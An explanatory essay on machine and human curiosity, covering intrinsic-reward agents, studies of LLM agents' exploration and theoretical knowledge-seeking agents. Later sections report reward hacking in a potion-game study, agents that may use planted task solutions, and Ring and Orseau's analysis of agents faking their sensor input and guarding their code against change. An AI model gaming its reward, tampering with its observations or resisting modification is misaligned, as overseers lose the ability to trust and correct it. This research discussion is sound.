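The effort of getting an answer generally made no clear difference to people's curiosity in Liquin's three experiments with 419 people, although people usually value a reward less if they have to work for it. In one experiment, 82 students saw 40 trivia questions and learned that they would have to press a key either 15 or 60 times for each answer. They rated their curiosity at 3.53 out of 7 when the answer took 15 presses and 3.56 when it took 60. In another, participants pressed the key to uncover the answer one letter at a time, and some could stop after the first letter. These people continued on 4.87 of 10 low-effort questions and 4.08 of 10 high-effort ones, so they noticed the effort. It clearly affected curiosity only among participants who had to continue and were already almost sure of the answer.

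In the remaining experiment, participants had nine seconds to find a hidden word before they could see the answer. They knew that over 70 per cent of earlier players had solved each easy puzzle and under 30 per cent each hard one, so they were less than half as likely to learn anything from a hard puzzle. Yet those who had to attempt every puzzle gave the two kinds almost identical curiosity ratings, 4.18 and 4.17. Liquin tentatively suggests that curiosity responds to an idealised picture of learning, in which people assume they will get the answer.

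This result can fit the machine models. A reinforcement-learning agent receives its intrinsic reward for an observation, and its policy also depends on how likely that observation is and how much effort it takes to get. If people's ratings measure the reward, effort should affect their choices but not their ratings, which is what happened. But the extra effort was small, about eight seconds of key-pressing in the first experiment, and was unrelated to the subject of the question. Liquin expects effort to affect curiosity when it is a sign that the material itself is hard to learn, as in a chemistry course.

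### Curiosity about a question

A person who wonders what the capital of Australia is will not be satisfied by an equally surprising fact about volcanoes. An agent rewarded for surprisal or information gain would accept either fact, because its reward depends only on the amount of information.

The philosopher Dennis Whitcomb argues in *Curiosity Was Framed* (2010) that curiosity is a desire for knowledge, so only knowledge satisfies it. A tourist given confident but wrong directions will stop asking, but she hasn't got what she wanted. A reward for changes in belief does not distinguish knowledge from false belief. If an agent starts with even odds between two answers and becomes 90 per cent sure of one, its information gain is 0.53 bits whether that answer is true or false.

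On Whitcomb's view, a curious creature might seem to need some idea of what knowledge is, which a baby or a monkey may not have. Jane Friedman, in *Question-Directed Attitudes* (2013), suggests instead that curiosity and wondering are attitudes to questions, while belief is an attitude to a statement that can be true or false. Someone who wonders where her keys are has not settled on any statement about them. Peter Carruthers, in *Basic Questions* (2018), argues that questioning is a basic attitude in its own right, present in animals and infants, and that it requires neither language nor thoughts about one's own knowledge. On this view, a rat could be curious about what is behind a door without thinking of itself as ignorant.

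If Carruthers is right, a machine might have questions too, in a limited sense. Linguists often treat a question as a set of possible answers, and a program can represent such a set as a variable $Q$ whose possible values are those answers. The program can then reward the agent only for information gain about $Q$, rather than about everything the agent does not know.

In the three-screen example, suppose the question is whether screen B shows 1s more than half the time. The agent starts with even odds, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. After the first 1, it is 75 per cent sure that the answer is yes, and its uncertainty has fallen by 0.19 bits. The same look provides 0.28 bits about the exact frequency of 1s, of which 0.09 are irrelevant to the question. After ten 1s, the agent is more than 99.9 per cent sure. It could still refine its estimate of the frequency, but it has almost nothing left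 to learn about the question, so its curiosity ends, as a person's often does once they have an answer.

An agent rewarded for prediction error in general has no such stopping point. Its exploration is what Berlyne called diversive, because it isn't trying to find out anything in particular. The robots that chose their own goals come closer to having a specific question, because a goal such as moving a ball raises the question of how to do it. But their designers supplied the range of possible goals, just as the designer chose $Q$ in the example above. People invent their own questions, and adding a value to each possible answer doesn't explain how they do it.

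The animal experiments don't establish whether a mouse is asking a question. Its choice could mean that it wants to know whether there will be water, or that it dislikes suspense in general. Researchers could test whether the mouse would accept equally uncertain news about something else, and whether the neurons that respond to promised information respond differently to the two subjects. Ajuwon and colleagues suggest more tests of this kind, with information about other individuals or the layout of a habitat. They also describe Eurasian jays that saw a magic trick in which an experimenter secretly swapped hidden food. The birds spent longer inspecting the cups when the food was not what they expected. They searched the relevant place after a prediction error, as an animal with a question would, but they may simply have a habit of searching where they last saw food.

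### Explaining the function without the feeling

A modeller can object that a theory of curiosity only has to explain its function, just as a theory of hunger can predict when an animal eats without describing what hunger feels like. This is a good objection where the evidence consists of choices, as it does for mice at their ports. It also works for selective curiosity, if researchers measure the added values independently.

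It is less convincing for the feeling, because being curious has effects beyond the search for an answer. Erdemli and colleagues cite studies in which unsatisfied curiosity made people seek other rewards, such as food. Curiosity also improves memory for the answer. Gruber and colleagues found in 2014 that it improved memory for unrelated things people came across while curious, though later work suggests this effect may be limited. A reward that arrives only with the answer wouldn't reproduce these effects in an agent. The agent would need a state that lasts from the question to the answer and changes how it stores and values everything in between.

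Whether curiosity is pleasant also makes a practical difference. If each second of not knowing carries a penalty and answers bring only relief, an agent should avoid questions it cannot quickly answer. If finding out also brings a reward large enough to outweigh that penalty, the agent should seek out questions, as people do when they buy a book of puzzles. A model can represent either case and predict how the agent will behave, but those predictions would be the same whether or not the agent felt anything.

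## Whether language models are curious

A language model learns by reducing prediction error. Its developers collect a huge amount of text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the model's weights $\theta$ to lower its average surprisal at each token, given the tokens before it:

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. The model learns to predict what comes next, as a curious agent's world model does. But this training includes no policy for deciding what to observe, because the developers choose the text.

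Suppose the training text is a long record of digits from the three screens, each labelled with its screen. By the end of training, the model's surprisal would be close to zero for screens A and B and 1 bit for screen C, the coin. If nine tenths of the record came from the coin, the model would spend most of its training on digits it could never learn to predict, and the objective would give it no way to get more digits from B.

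Most models go through further training, in which people or programs give extrinsic rewards for useful answers. Developers also connect models to tools, so that a model can run a command, read the result and decide what to do next. Such a system, usually called a large language model (LLM) agent, chooses some of its own observations.

Whether that makes a language model curious depends on what "curious" means. A system has a curious *style* if its text sounds inquisitive. It shows curious *behaviour* if it seeks out information it lacks and uses what it finds. It has a curiosity *mechanism* if some part of it favours actions because they are likely to improve its predictions. A model can pick up the style by imitation, since its training text includes writing by many curious people. Curious behaviour is harder to imitate, but it can have causes other than a curiosity mechanism, such as an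 instruction to explore.

### Five conditions for a mechanism

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current LLM agents don't explore curiously but "stochastically", by drawing varied outputs from a model that stays the same. They want researchers to call an agent curious only if it meets certain conditions, which they take from the tradition of curious machines that began with Schmidhuber, who is one of the paper's authors. They also propose behavioural tests for the first four:

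| Condition | What the agent has to do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions, as opposed to predicting its own output | The agent predicts a result before acting, and researchers score the prediction |
| Update from interaction | Improve these predictions during an episode because of what it observes | Its error on new cases falls more than that of a control agent without the observations |
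| Act to learn | Choose actions partly by where it expects its predictions to improve | Among actions of similar value for the task, it prefers the more informative one, and stops doing so when researchers remove the intrinsic signal |
| Retain the improvement | Keep what it has learned after the observations leave its context window, the text it can take in at once | Its accuracy survives a reset that spares its stored memory, but not one that erases the memory too |
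| Choose what to investigate | Set its own questions | None proposed |

An agent that meets the first four conditions is curious about a subject that someone has given it. The fifth condition applies only to open-ended curiosity, where nobody gives the agent a subject.

Amayuelas and colleagues illustrate the difference with two agents that study a new material. One generates many different hypotheses, tests them in no particular order and adds the failures to its context. The other keeps several competing hypotheses, works out what each predicts for every possible experiment, and runs the experiment that would best distinguish them. Both agents try many different things, but only the second chooses its experiments for what it can learn from them.

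These conditions define curiosity as learning how an environment works, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. The trained mice that waited at the information port would probably not meet the conditions, because they had nothing left to learn about the rules, even though the researchers were investigating a form of curiosity.

The paper also treats systems differently according to how much of their design researchers can inspect. If a neural network might be doing the relevant computation internally, Amayuelas and colleagues conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in that system. This rule is sensible, but it covers most ordinary LLM agents, whose choices come from one large network. It therefore supports a weaker claim than the paper's headline claim that current agents do not explore curiously.

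### Learning without changing the weights

The most serious objection to this position is that language models do learn during a conversation. After reading a row of 1s from screen B, a model gives the next 1 a higher probability than it did at the start, though its weights haven't changed. Amayuelas and colleagues cite a theory that describes this in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference. In this theory, the model learns many patterns that a text might follow during training, and the context then shifts probability towards those that fit. If so, the model's predictions improve because of what it observes, which is what learning progress means.

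Amayuelas and colleagues concede that in-context learning can meet the first two conditions, with some limitations, and treat it as a borderline case. But they reply that it does not by itself make the agent act to learn, because the model's predictions improve without guiding its choice of action. The improvement also disappears once the observations drop out of the context window.

The concession weakens their argument that a language model is only a fixed function from context to prediction. An agent that uses Laplace's rule on screen B is also a fixed function, since it always turns the same record into the same prediction, but it still learns because its record grows.

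Retaining the improvement also seems less essential to curiosity than the other conditions. A person with severe amnesia may forget what they learn within minutes and still be curious during those minutes. Retention determines whether curiosity leads to lasting knowledge, and a developer can provide some retention by letting the agent keep notes.

The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the agent acts *in order to* learn. The three screens would make a simple test, because none of them gives an extrinsic reward and only B is informative. A language model might well choose B, but it could do so because its training text contains many discussions of curiosity and of similar puzzles, and B is what a curious character would choose. To rule this out, researchers would have to remove the intrinsic signal and see whether the preference disappeared, but an ordinary language model has no separate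 signal to remove.

Elmoznino and colleagues took a step towards such a signal by training policies on the learning progress of a frozen in-context learner, but Amayuelas and colleagues point out that this works only when the agent's actions do not change the environment. Models also do not always use their context well without help. In *Exploring exploration with foundation agents in interactive environments*, recent models struggled to improve from one trial to the next in a game with hidden causal rules, but they did improve when the researchers prompted them to summarise their observations at regular intervals.

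### Surprising answers and surprising events

Some training methods for language models are already named after curiosity. A common problem in reinforcement learning is that a model rewarded for correct answers tends to settle on a few ways of answering and stop trying others. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025), short for curiosity-driven exploration, tries to counter this by adding a bonus based on the perplexity of the model's own answer. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token in bits, so it is 8 if the model was in effect choosing among eight equally likely tokens at every step.

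The researchers also limit the bonus, because otherwise the model could earn it by producing improbable nonsense. For a question $q$ and an answer $o$, the bonus before any overall weighting is

$$\min\!\left(\frac{|r(q,o)|}{\kappa},\; \alpha B(q,o)\right)$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $B$ measures how surprising the answer was to the model, $\alpha$ rescales that measure, and $\kappa$ sets the limit. If $\kappa$ is 2, for example, the bonus can never exceed half the size of the ordinary reward. An answer with a reward of zero gets no bonus at all.

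This is a reasonable way to keep a model's answers varied, but it doesn't measure the kind of surprise that matters for curiosity about the world. A model asked to predict what screen B will show next could earn a bonus for giving the right answer in an unusual way, without looking at the screen. Amayuelas and colleagues therefore say that the method fails their first condition, and they make the same criticism of a similar method, CoVo.

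Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, reward surprise at the environment instead. Their system plays a text game in which water makes a seed grow, a grown plant makes a small baby animal grow, and two grown plants make a large baby animal grow. The game has no score. The system has three parts:

- The *Statistician* is a language model that predicts what will happen after each action. Its prompt contains a set of hypotheses about the game, written in ordinary English.
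- The *Experimenter* acts in the game, and receives a reward equal to the Statistician's surprisal at the result.
- The *Scientist* is a language model that reads the recent results and proposes new hypotheses. The program scores them by how probable they make those results. It always accepts a better set, and sometimes accepts a worse one, with a probability that shrinks as the score gets worse.

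The Experimenter's reward is Schmidhuber's original error-based one, but the Scientist improves the world model by rewriting its hypotheses instead of changing its weights. Levy and colleagues compared this reward with two others, both based on the absolute change in surprisal after the Scientist revised the hypotheses. One measured the change separately for each event, and the other averaged it within six types of event that the researchers defined. In the table, 0 means the hypotheses did not improve the predictions over the whole run, and 1 would mean perfect predictions throughout.

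| How the Experimenter chose its actions | Growing a plant | Growing a small animal | Growing a large animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Reward for prediction error | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Reward for learning progress, by type of event | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Reward for learning progress, by single event | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Prediction error worked best as a reward, but the game was well suited to it. More complicated events took longer to describe, which made them harder for the language model to predict, so the reward led the Experimenter straight to them. The game also has no equivalent of the noisy TV. Learning progress was hard to estimate from single events, and the Experimenter that used it spent most of its time moving around. Levy and colleagues do not expect the link between how complicated an event is and how hard it is to predict to hold in more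 complex environments.

The Statistician's knowledge was also limited. With the hypotheses found by the error-seeking Experimenter, the correct result for growing a plant was among its three most likely predictions 74 per cent of the time, up from 0, but for growing a small animal the figure reached only 2 per cent. When the researchers changed the wording of the game, it fell back to 0 for every kind of growth. The Scientist had often filled its hypotheses with examples copied from the game instead of general rules.

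Amayuelas and colleagues cite WorldLLM as an example of their first four conditions, which seems generous for two of them. They say that ordinary reinforcement learning does not count as updating from interaction because the weights change between episodes rather than during them. But WorldLLM also revises its hypotheses between batches of play, and its Experimenter trained on about 1.4 million actions in a full run. Levy and colleagues also warn that the system can forget, because the Scientist uses only the latest batch.

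Even if WorldLLM qualifies as curious, its curiosity comes from the Experimenter, not from a language model. The language models predict and explain, while the Experimenter, a conventional curious agent, chooses what to explore. It is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and it receives a symbolic description of the game instead of text. Levy and colleagues suggest using a language model as the Experimenter in future.

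Amayuelas and colleagues mention other systems that choose actions for the information they are likely to yield. SENSEI trains a world model and explores where that model is most uncertain. AutoDiscovery prompts a language model to estimate how likely a hypothesis is before and after an experiment on real data, and uses the change in the estimate, a form of Bayesian surprise, to decide which hypotheses to pursue.

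A system must do more than save experience to belong on this list. Reflexion writes notes on its failures, and Voyager, an agent that plays *Minecraft*, builds a library of working code. Both perform better because of what they store, but neither scores its predictions about the environment, so neither can identify where those predictions would improve.

### Finding a new problem

Language models can already do research within limits that people set. The AI Scientist generates and tests hypotheses, and AlphaEvolve improves programs according to a score. Both choose their own smaller goals, but Amayuelas and colleagues argue that they do not choose what to investigate, because people define the problem and the measure of success. AutoDiscovery comes closer because it has no assigned research goal, but it works only with datasets that people give it.

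Schmidhuber described a method for inventing problems in *POWERPLAY* (2011), long before language models became popular. The system starts with a problem solver, which may be able to do very little, and repeats these steps:

1. It searches through pairs, each consisting of a new task and a change to the solver.
2. It looks for a pair in which the changed solver can do the new task and the old solver can't.
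3. It checks that the changed solver can still do every task it learned before.
4. It keeps the change, adds the task to the list and starts again.

The search tries pairs roughly in order of how much computation and memory they need, given what the system has already learned, so it tends to find the simplest problem that the solver can't yet solve. On the three screens, one possible task is to predict B's next ten digits, and the matching change is a rule that always answers 1. Once the solver has this rule, the task no longer counts as new. Predicting the coin's next ten digits never qualifies, because no change would make the solver reliably succeed.

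The third step also prevents the system from earning credit by forgetting a skill and learning it again, which simpler rewards for progress allow. But the steps do not distinguish important problems from trivial ones. A solver that can count to 1,000 might set itself the task of counting to 1,001. If the system's way of describing tasks makes such problems easy to find, it could spend a long time on them.

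A language model might help select new tasks worth trying, because it was trained on a great deal of text about what people find interesting. Several recent systems use language models this way. They rely on the assumption that a model's choices of goal resemble a person's.

### Five models choose their own potions

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, tested that assumption with the potion game in which people tended to pursue recipes they were close to working out. They turned the game into text and had each of five models play it 50 times. On each turn, the model chose a potion and a sequence of ingredients, and it could see its earlier attempts. A final test covered all six potions, as in the original experiment. The researchers compared the models' results with those of the 175 people who had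 played the original game.

| Player | Successful attempts during play (%) | Score on the final test (%) | Chose the same potion as on the previous turn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 64 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 99 | 53 |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 22 | 93 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68 | 19 | 94 |
| Centaur | 26 | 17 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 16 | 93 |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe that worked and kept making that potion. Its median score on the final test was 17 per cent, the score for knowing one potion out of six. Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, although nobody had offered the model a reward for full flasks. A model that has spent much of its training earning rewards for correct answers may treat each full flask as a success.

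Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated itself just as much, but usually without having found a recipe. It did much better when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves, succeeding in 45 per cent of its attempts, so its result depends partly on how they presented the game. Centaur also did poorly, even though its developers had trained it on data from psychology experiments to behave like a person.

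Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It repeated potions and chose easy ones about as often as people did, and it learned almost every recipe. But it tried ingredients in a systematic order less often, about four times per game by the researchers' count, compared with an average of 13 for people. Its performance also varied less across its 50 games than performance varied from person to person.

Letting the models reason step by step changed little overall. It raised GPT-5's success rate during play to 99 per cent but its test score only to 32 per cent, and the model still chose the same potion 98 per cent of the time. Gemini repeated its choices less and got every potion on the test right. Telling the models to answer as human participants made no consistent difference.

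These behavioural results are good evidence that GPT-5 and Qwen3, set up in this way, did not use their free choices to learn what they didn't know. Gemini behaved as a curious player might, but the results don't identify the cause, because the researchers compared summaries of the games and did not test which signal, such as latent learning progress, best predicted the model's choices.

The five models are also old by the standards of the field. All were available in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer ones. Molinaro and colleagues checked GPT-5.4, which played the original version of the game on screen, and report that their conclusions held. But one of the five models differed so much from the rest that the results are weak evidence about language models as a class.

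### Agents that walk past the answer

A drive to resolve prediction error should be clearest when an agent finds something relevant that it did not expect. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) created such situations by planting complete solutions in the environments of three sets of tasks for LLM agents. They counted how often the agents saw a solution and how often they used it.

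In Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a computer's command line, they found the solution in 79 to 81 per cent of runs but used it in only 37 to 50 per cent. The gap was much wider in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps. They saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in more than 90 per cent of attempts, but used it in fewer than 7 per cent.

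Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents lack "environmental curiosity", the ability to notice and investigate observations that are unexpected but relevant. In their account, agents use the environment to fetch information they already expect to need, not to revise their plans. The Eurasian jays that searched the cups after a magic trick showed more curiosity in this respect, because an unexpected result changed what they did next.

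An agent might also have a good reason to ignore a ready-made solution, because developers train models not to cheat and using a command that hands over the answer looks a lot like cheating. Engländer and colleagues have some evidence that this is not the whole explanation. How often agents used the planted solutions depended on their tools, the computation they could spend on a task, and their training data. The set-ups that made agents use the solutions most also gave the best results on the original tasks, which had no planted solutions. Honesty alone would not produce that pattern. Still, even the agents with the best combination ignored the solutions they found in most trials.

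A better test of curiosity would plant something surprising and useful that isn't an answer, such as a note that one of the tools behaves differently from its description. An agent could investigate it without any suspicion of cheating.

### Questions that sound curious

In conversation, the obvious sign of curiosity is a question. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) classified the questions that assistants asked in four public collections of conversations. They counted a question as curiosity-oriented if it explored a gap in knowledge, a cause, an alternative, an assumption, another person's perspective or a hypothetical case. They did not count requests for instructions or offers to continue.

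Only 17 to 28 per cent of the questions counted as curious, depending on the collection. The classification seems fairly reliable, since human judges agreed with the automatic labels on whether a question was curious in 92 per cent of the cases they checked. But people wrote the assistant's side of OASST1, one of the four collections, so its figures describe human writers. The other three mostly cover older models.

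Borah and colleagues do not claim that the questions reveal anything about a model's inner state. Their categories suit a study of how questions affect users, but fit a theory of curiosity less well. They count "What assumptions are you making?" as curious, although a model may ask it only to make the user think, as a teacher does. They do not count "What do you mean by X?", which is often the better example if curiosity means seeking information, because the answer would reduce the model's uncertainty about what the user wants.

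The curious questions tended to come before more curious replies. Borah and colleagues paired each one with a similar exchange in which the model had asked an ordinary question. In the three collections with real model output, the user's next message expressed curiosity about 10 to 14 percentage points more often after the curious question. This correlation may not be causal, since a user who is already interested may draw out such questions. When the team followed conversations over five further messages from the user, the difference was reversed for the first three.

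In a separate study, 50 people compared a direct answer, an ordinary question and a curious one. They usually preferred the direct answer, but more often said that the curious question would make them want to keep exploring the subject. They welcomed questions most when seeking advice or working on something creative. A small trial suggested that a prompt instruction is enough to make a model ask more curious questions. These findings are evidence about conversational style. They would be evidence of curious behaviour if models chose the questions whose answers they most needed, and then used those answers.

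### Thirty hours on an island

The most striking evidence of curious behaviour comes from agents that had no task. In *Is this machine playing?*, an MIT study, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 copies of an agent on identical simulated islands for 30 hours each. The agent, named Eko, ran on Claude Opus 4.7. It read a text description of its surroundings and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw objects. Each island had several raised platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour, the researchers put the objects back in place and cleared the agent's context, but let it keep its notes.

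The agents stacked towers, climbed, drew patterns with the cubes and invented versions of bowling and basketball. Some also ran what look like proper experiments. One agent noticed that a block flew unusually far when the agent jumped before throwing it, and guessed that the block inherited the agent's speed. It predicted that a block thrown while the agent was falling would go less far, and confirmed this. Six agents discovered that jumping made a throw go farther. The researchers had not known about this rule, which an AI coding tool had added when it wrote the simulator.

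The agents' instructions contributed a lot to this behaviour. Eko's personality file included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily" and a statement that Eko loved exploring and learning. The template for the agent's notes included instructions to mark hypotheses as unverified and to write down what would confirm or refute them, which comes close to asking for experiments. Whenever the agent stopped, an automatic message told it to carry on doing whatever it wanted. The hourly resets also helped, because in earlier trials the agents had become less active after a few hours and often got stuck doing nothing.

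Nobody asked the agents to play or gave them a goal, as Cloos and colleagues stress, but the agents were acting the part of a curious character and did what such a character would do. Although the researchers also ran five agents without the personality file and with a shorter system prompt, all 13 agents in the main experiment, which included the tests of learning, had the file.

What the agents learned was real, whatever made them explore. After the 30 hours, each had an hour to pursue each of four goals, and the researchers compared it with new agents that had the same model and instructions but empty notes:

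- Asked to build as many five-block towers as possible, 8 of the 13 experienced agents built more than two, compared with 2 of the 13 new ones. The island has only enough cubes for two, so the others needed blocks that the agents could make by throwing the rock hard.
- Experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, and new agents 3.5.
- Only three experienced agents failed to throw a block onto that point from the ground, whereas more than half of the new ones failed.
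- When the goal was to build the tallest tower, the two groups did about equally well.

The researchers then deleted every mention of making blocks with the rock from one agent's notes. Its average fell from six towers to two, and its other scores did not change. Another agent had wrongly noted that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted that note.

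This comes close to the test that Amayuelas and colleagues propose for retaining an improvement. The notes survived every hourly reset, and deleting them removed the skill. The results also suggest that the agents updated from interaction, but the researchers measured performance, not the accuracy of predictions. A prompt and a folder of text files were enough to supply the memory, although Amayuelas and colleagues say that prompting cannot make up for what in-context learning lacks.

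The study does not establish that the agents acted to learn. It compares agents with 30 hours of experience on the island to agents with none, so it can't separate the effect of curiosity from the effect of spending time there. Agents that followed a list of assigned chores for 30 hours might have learned as much. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same amount of time and let only one group choose what to do.

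The way some agents spent their time also counts against a mechanism based on learning progress. One agent drew a picture with the cubes in each of 25 consecutive sessions, checking its notes every time for a shape it had not made yet. It never recorded the combination of jumping and moving that the other twelve used to climb, and it never reached a platform. An agent rewarded for improving its predictions would probably have stopped drawing long before the last picture, since it still had every platform on the island to explore.

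## What a curiosity reward does to an agent's motives

An agent can seek information as a means to something else or as an end in itself. The essay *maximal curiousity is not useful* notes that people usually care about the truth because it helps them make useful predictions. A child who loves dinosaurs, however, has no such reason for learning about them. A curiosity reward makes information an end in itself. The two motives lead to similar behaviour while the information is useful, but once it isn't, only an agent that values information for its own sake will keep seeking it.

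Suppose the agent with the three screens can now either work or watch a screen at each tick. Working earns 0.5 per tick. At the end of the day the agent must guess the next digit on screen B, and a correct guess earns 6. An agent with no curiosity reward will look at B exactly once. Without looking, it would guess right half the time. One look raises that to two thirds, which adds 1 to its expected earnings, while the agent gives up only 0.5 by not working. A second look would provide about 0.2 bits of information on average, but it can't improve the guess. If the same digit appears, the guess stays the same, and if the other one appears, the odds are even again. Two more looks after the first would raise the chance of a correct guess to 70 per cent, which adds 0.2 to expected earnings, but the agent would give up 1 by not working.

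If the researchers cancel the guess, this agent never looks at B, but an agent with a strong enough curiosity reward still does. A similar test uses the last tick of an episode, when nothing the agent learns can help it later. An agent that still gives up task reward to look is treating information as an end. The mice that gave up water for information they could not use behaved the same way.

But habit can produce the same result. An agent that learned its policy where information was usually useful may keep looking for it after it stops being useful, as starlings may do in the laboratory. So the test is convincing only if the agent has had enough experience of useless information to lose the habit.

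### Adding curiosity to a task

When a designer adds curiosity to a task, the weight $\beta$ on the intrinsic reward sets how many points each bit is worth. Suppose $\beta$ is 2, the task still gives a reward of 0.5 a tick, there is no guess at the end of the day, and the agent looks only one step ahead. The table lists the value of each option, assuming B keeps showing 1s.

| Option | Value if rewarded for surprisal | Value if rewarded for learning progress |
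|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First look at B | 2.00 | 0.83 |
| Second look at B | 1.84 | 0.62 |
| Third look at B | 1.62 | 0.48 |
| Any look at the coin, C | 2.00 | 0 |

The agent rewarded for surprisal ends up watching the coin forever and never works, while the one rewarded for learning progress watches B twice and then goes to work.

The learning-progress values are averages over what B might show. Before the second look, the agent assigns a probability of two in three to another 1, which would bring 0.170 bits of progress, and one in three to a 0, which would bring 0.585. The average is 0.308 bits, or 0.62 after weighting. Since B shows another 1, the agent receives only 0.34, less than it would have received by working.

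No value of the weight $\beta$ makes the surprisal agent study B and then return to work. If $\beta$ is above 0.5, the agent watches the coin forever, and if $\beta$ is below 0.5, it never looks at any screen. A larger weight only delays the learning-progress agent's return to work. With a weight of 20, it watches B about 40 times before returning.

That return depends on the agent running out of things to learn. If an unfamiliar screen appeared at every tick, the agent could always earn 0.83 from a first look, and even the learning-progress agent would never do any work. The weight on curiosity can also be too small, as it was in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the points for opening easier doors outweighed curiosity about the last two.

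A designer can also keep the two motives separate. In *AIXIjs*, Aslanides describes an agent called BayesExp that pursues extrinsic reward until the information it expects from exploring exceeds a threshold. It then explores for a while purely for information. With a threshold of 0.1 bits and one look at a time, such an agent would look at B five times, whether the task's reward was 0.5 or 500 per tick. This makes exploration more reliable, but the agent ignores the reward it gives up by exploring.

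### Agents rewarded only for knowledge

Some theorists have removed the task. They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones a higher prior probability, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) replaces AIXI's reward with the goal of exploring the world as well as possible, so the agent needs no teacher.

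Such an agent gives each possible environment $\nu$ a weight $w(\nu)$ and predicts the next observation by averaging over them:

$$\xi(o \mid h, a) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\, \nu(o \mid h, a)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far and $a$ is the action. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, distinguish two agents that plan ahead. The entropy-seeking agent's reward is its surprisal under $\xi$, and the information-seeking agent's reward is its information gain about which environment it is in. Entropy-seeking suits deterministic environments, where an observation can surprise the agent only if it rules out some hypothesis. Orseau told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that the 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever.

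Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, corrected this with the information-seeking reward. Their agent works with any countable set of hypotheses about environments that may be partly random. Like other Bayesian agents of this kind, it needs the true environment to be among them. Orseau and colleagues show that the agent does not treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. AIXI, by contrast, eventually learns how good its own policy is but may never learn what it would have gained by behaving differently.

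They also show that the agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. This result depends on rewarding the *gain* in knowledge, because a trap where every observation is the same offers nothing to learn. As in the dark-room problem, an agent whose goal was to predict its future perfectly might jump into such a trap, because it would then have nothing left to predict.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes that knowledge-seeking agents can concentrate on exploration because it is their whole purpose, so they have no conflict between exploring and using what they have learned. They are still ideals rather than practical designs. Leike and Hutter prove that, if the agent plans over a finite period, a program could get as close as required to the agent's best policy, but might never be able to detect when it was close enough.

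### A device that fakes observations

An agent that can interfere with its own sensors may be able to earn its reward without doing what the designer intended. Ring and Orseau studied this problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) with an imaginary "delusion box" that sits between the environment and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent acts on the environment and gives the box a program that can replace the incoming observation with any other.

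They compared four agents, all with unlimited computing power:

- The *reinforcement-learning agent* receives its reward as part of its observations, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward.
- The *goal-seeking agent* recognises success by what it observes, so it programs the box to show the goal when this is quicker than reaching it.
- The *prediction-seeking agent* earns a point for each correct prediction, so it programs the box to show a simple sequence and stops seeing the world.
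- The *knowledge-seeking agent* tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can, so it has no lasting use for the box.

The first agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists before using it. Ring and Orseau calculate that it will use the box at the latest when it thinks the probability that the box exists is above $1/(2-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward it expects without the box. If it expects an average of 0.5 out of a maximum of 1, the threshold is two thirds.

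The knowledge-seeker can learn that the box exists, but after that it would only be reading back its own program, and the rest of the environment would remain unknown. Orseau stated the general principle in the interview with Muehlhauser: "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property, though he was not sure.

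Ring and Orseau do not prove their results as theorems, so they call them "statements" and support them with "arguments". Their argument about the knowledge-seeker covers a version that already knows how the environment responds, and they expect the version that has to learn to behave similarly. They claim only that the knowledge-seeker will not use the box "consistently". The agent is also entropy-seeking, so the argument depends on the environment being deterministic.

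Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agents' code, so the agents now have something to lose. An agent that can set its own reward to the maximum now cares only about keeping its code unchanged, and under some conditions it behaves just like an agent designed only to survive. The knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code to keep learning, but survival alone isn't enough for it, because an agent can stay intact without learning anything. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. Their result supports this only in that the knowledge-seeker stays interested in the real world, and an agent with that interest can still do terrible things there.

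### The danger of thorough exploration

An agent that explores thoroughly may also destroy itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove this for agents with a particular guarantee. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment $\nu$, its expected reward eventually approaches the best that any policy could achieve from the same point:

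$$V^*_\nu(h) - V^\pi_\nu(h) \to 0$$

Here $V^\pi_\nu(h)$ is the value of the agent's policy after history $h$, and $V^*_\nu(h)$ is the value of the best policy from there. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it compares the two policies from the same point. An agent in a hopeless trap meets it, because no policy could do better from inside the trap.

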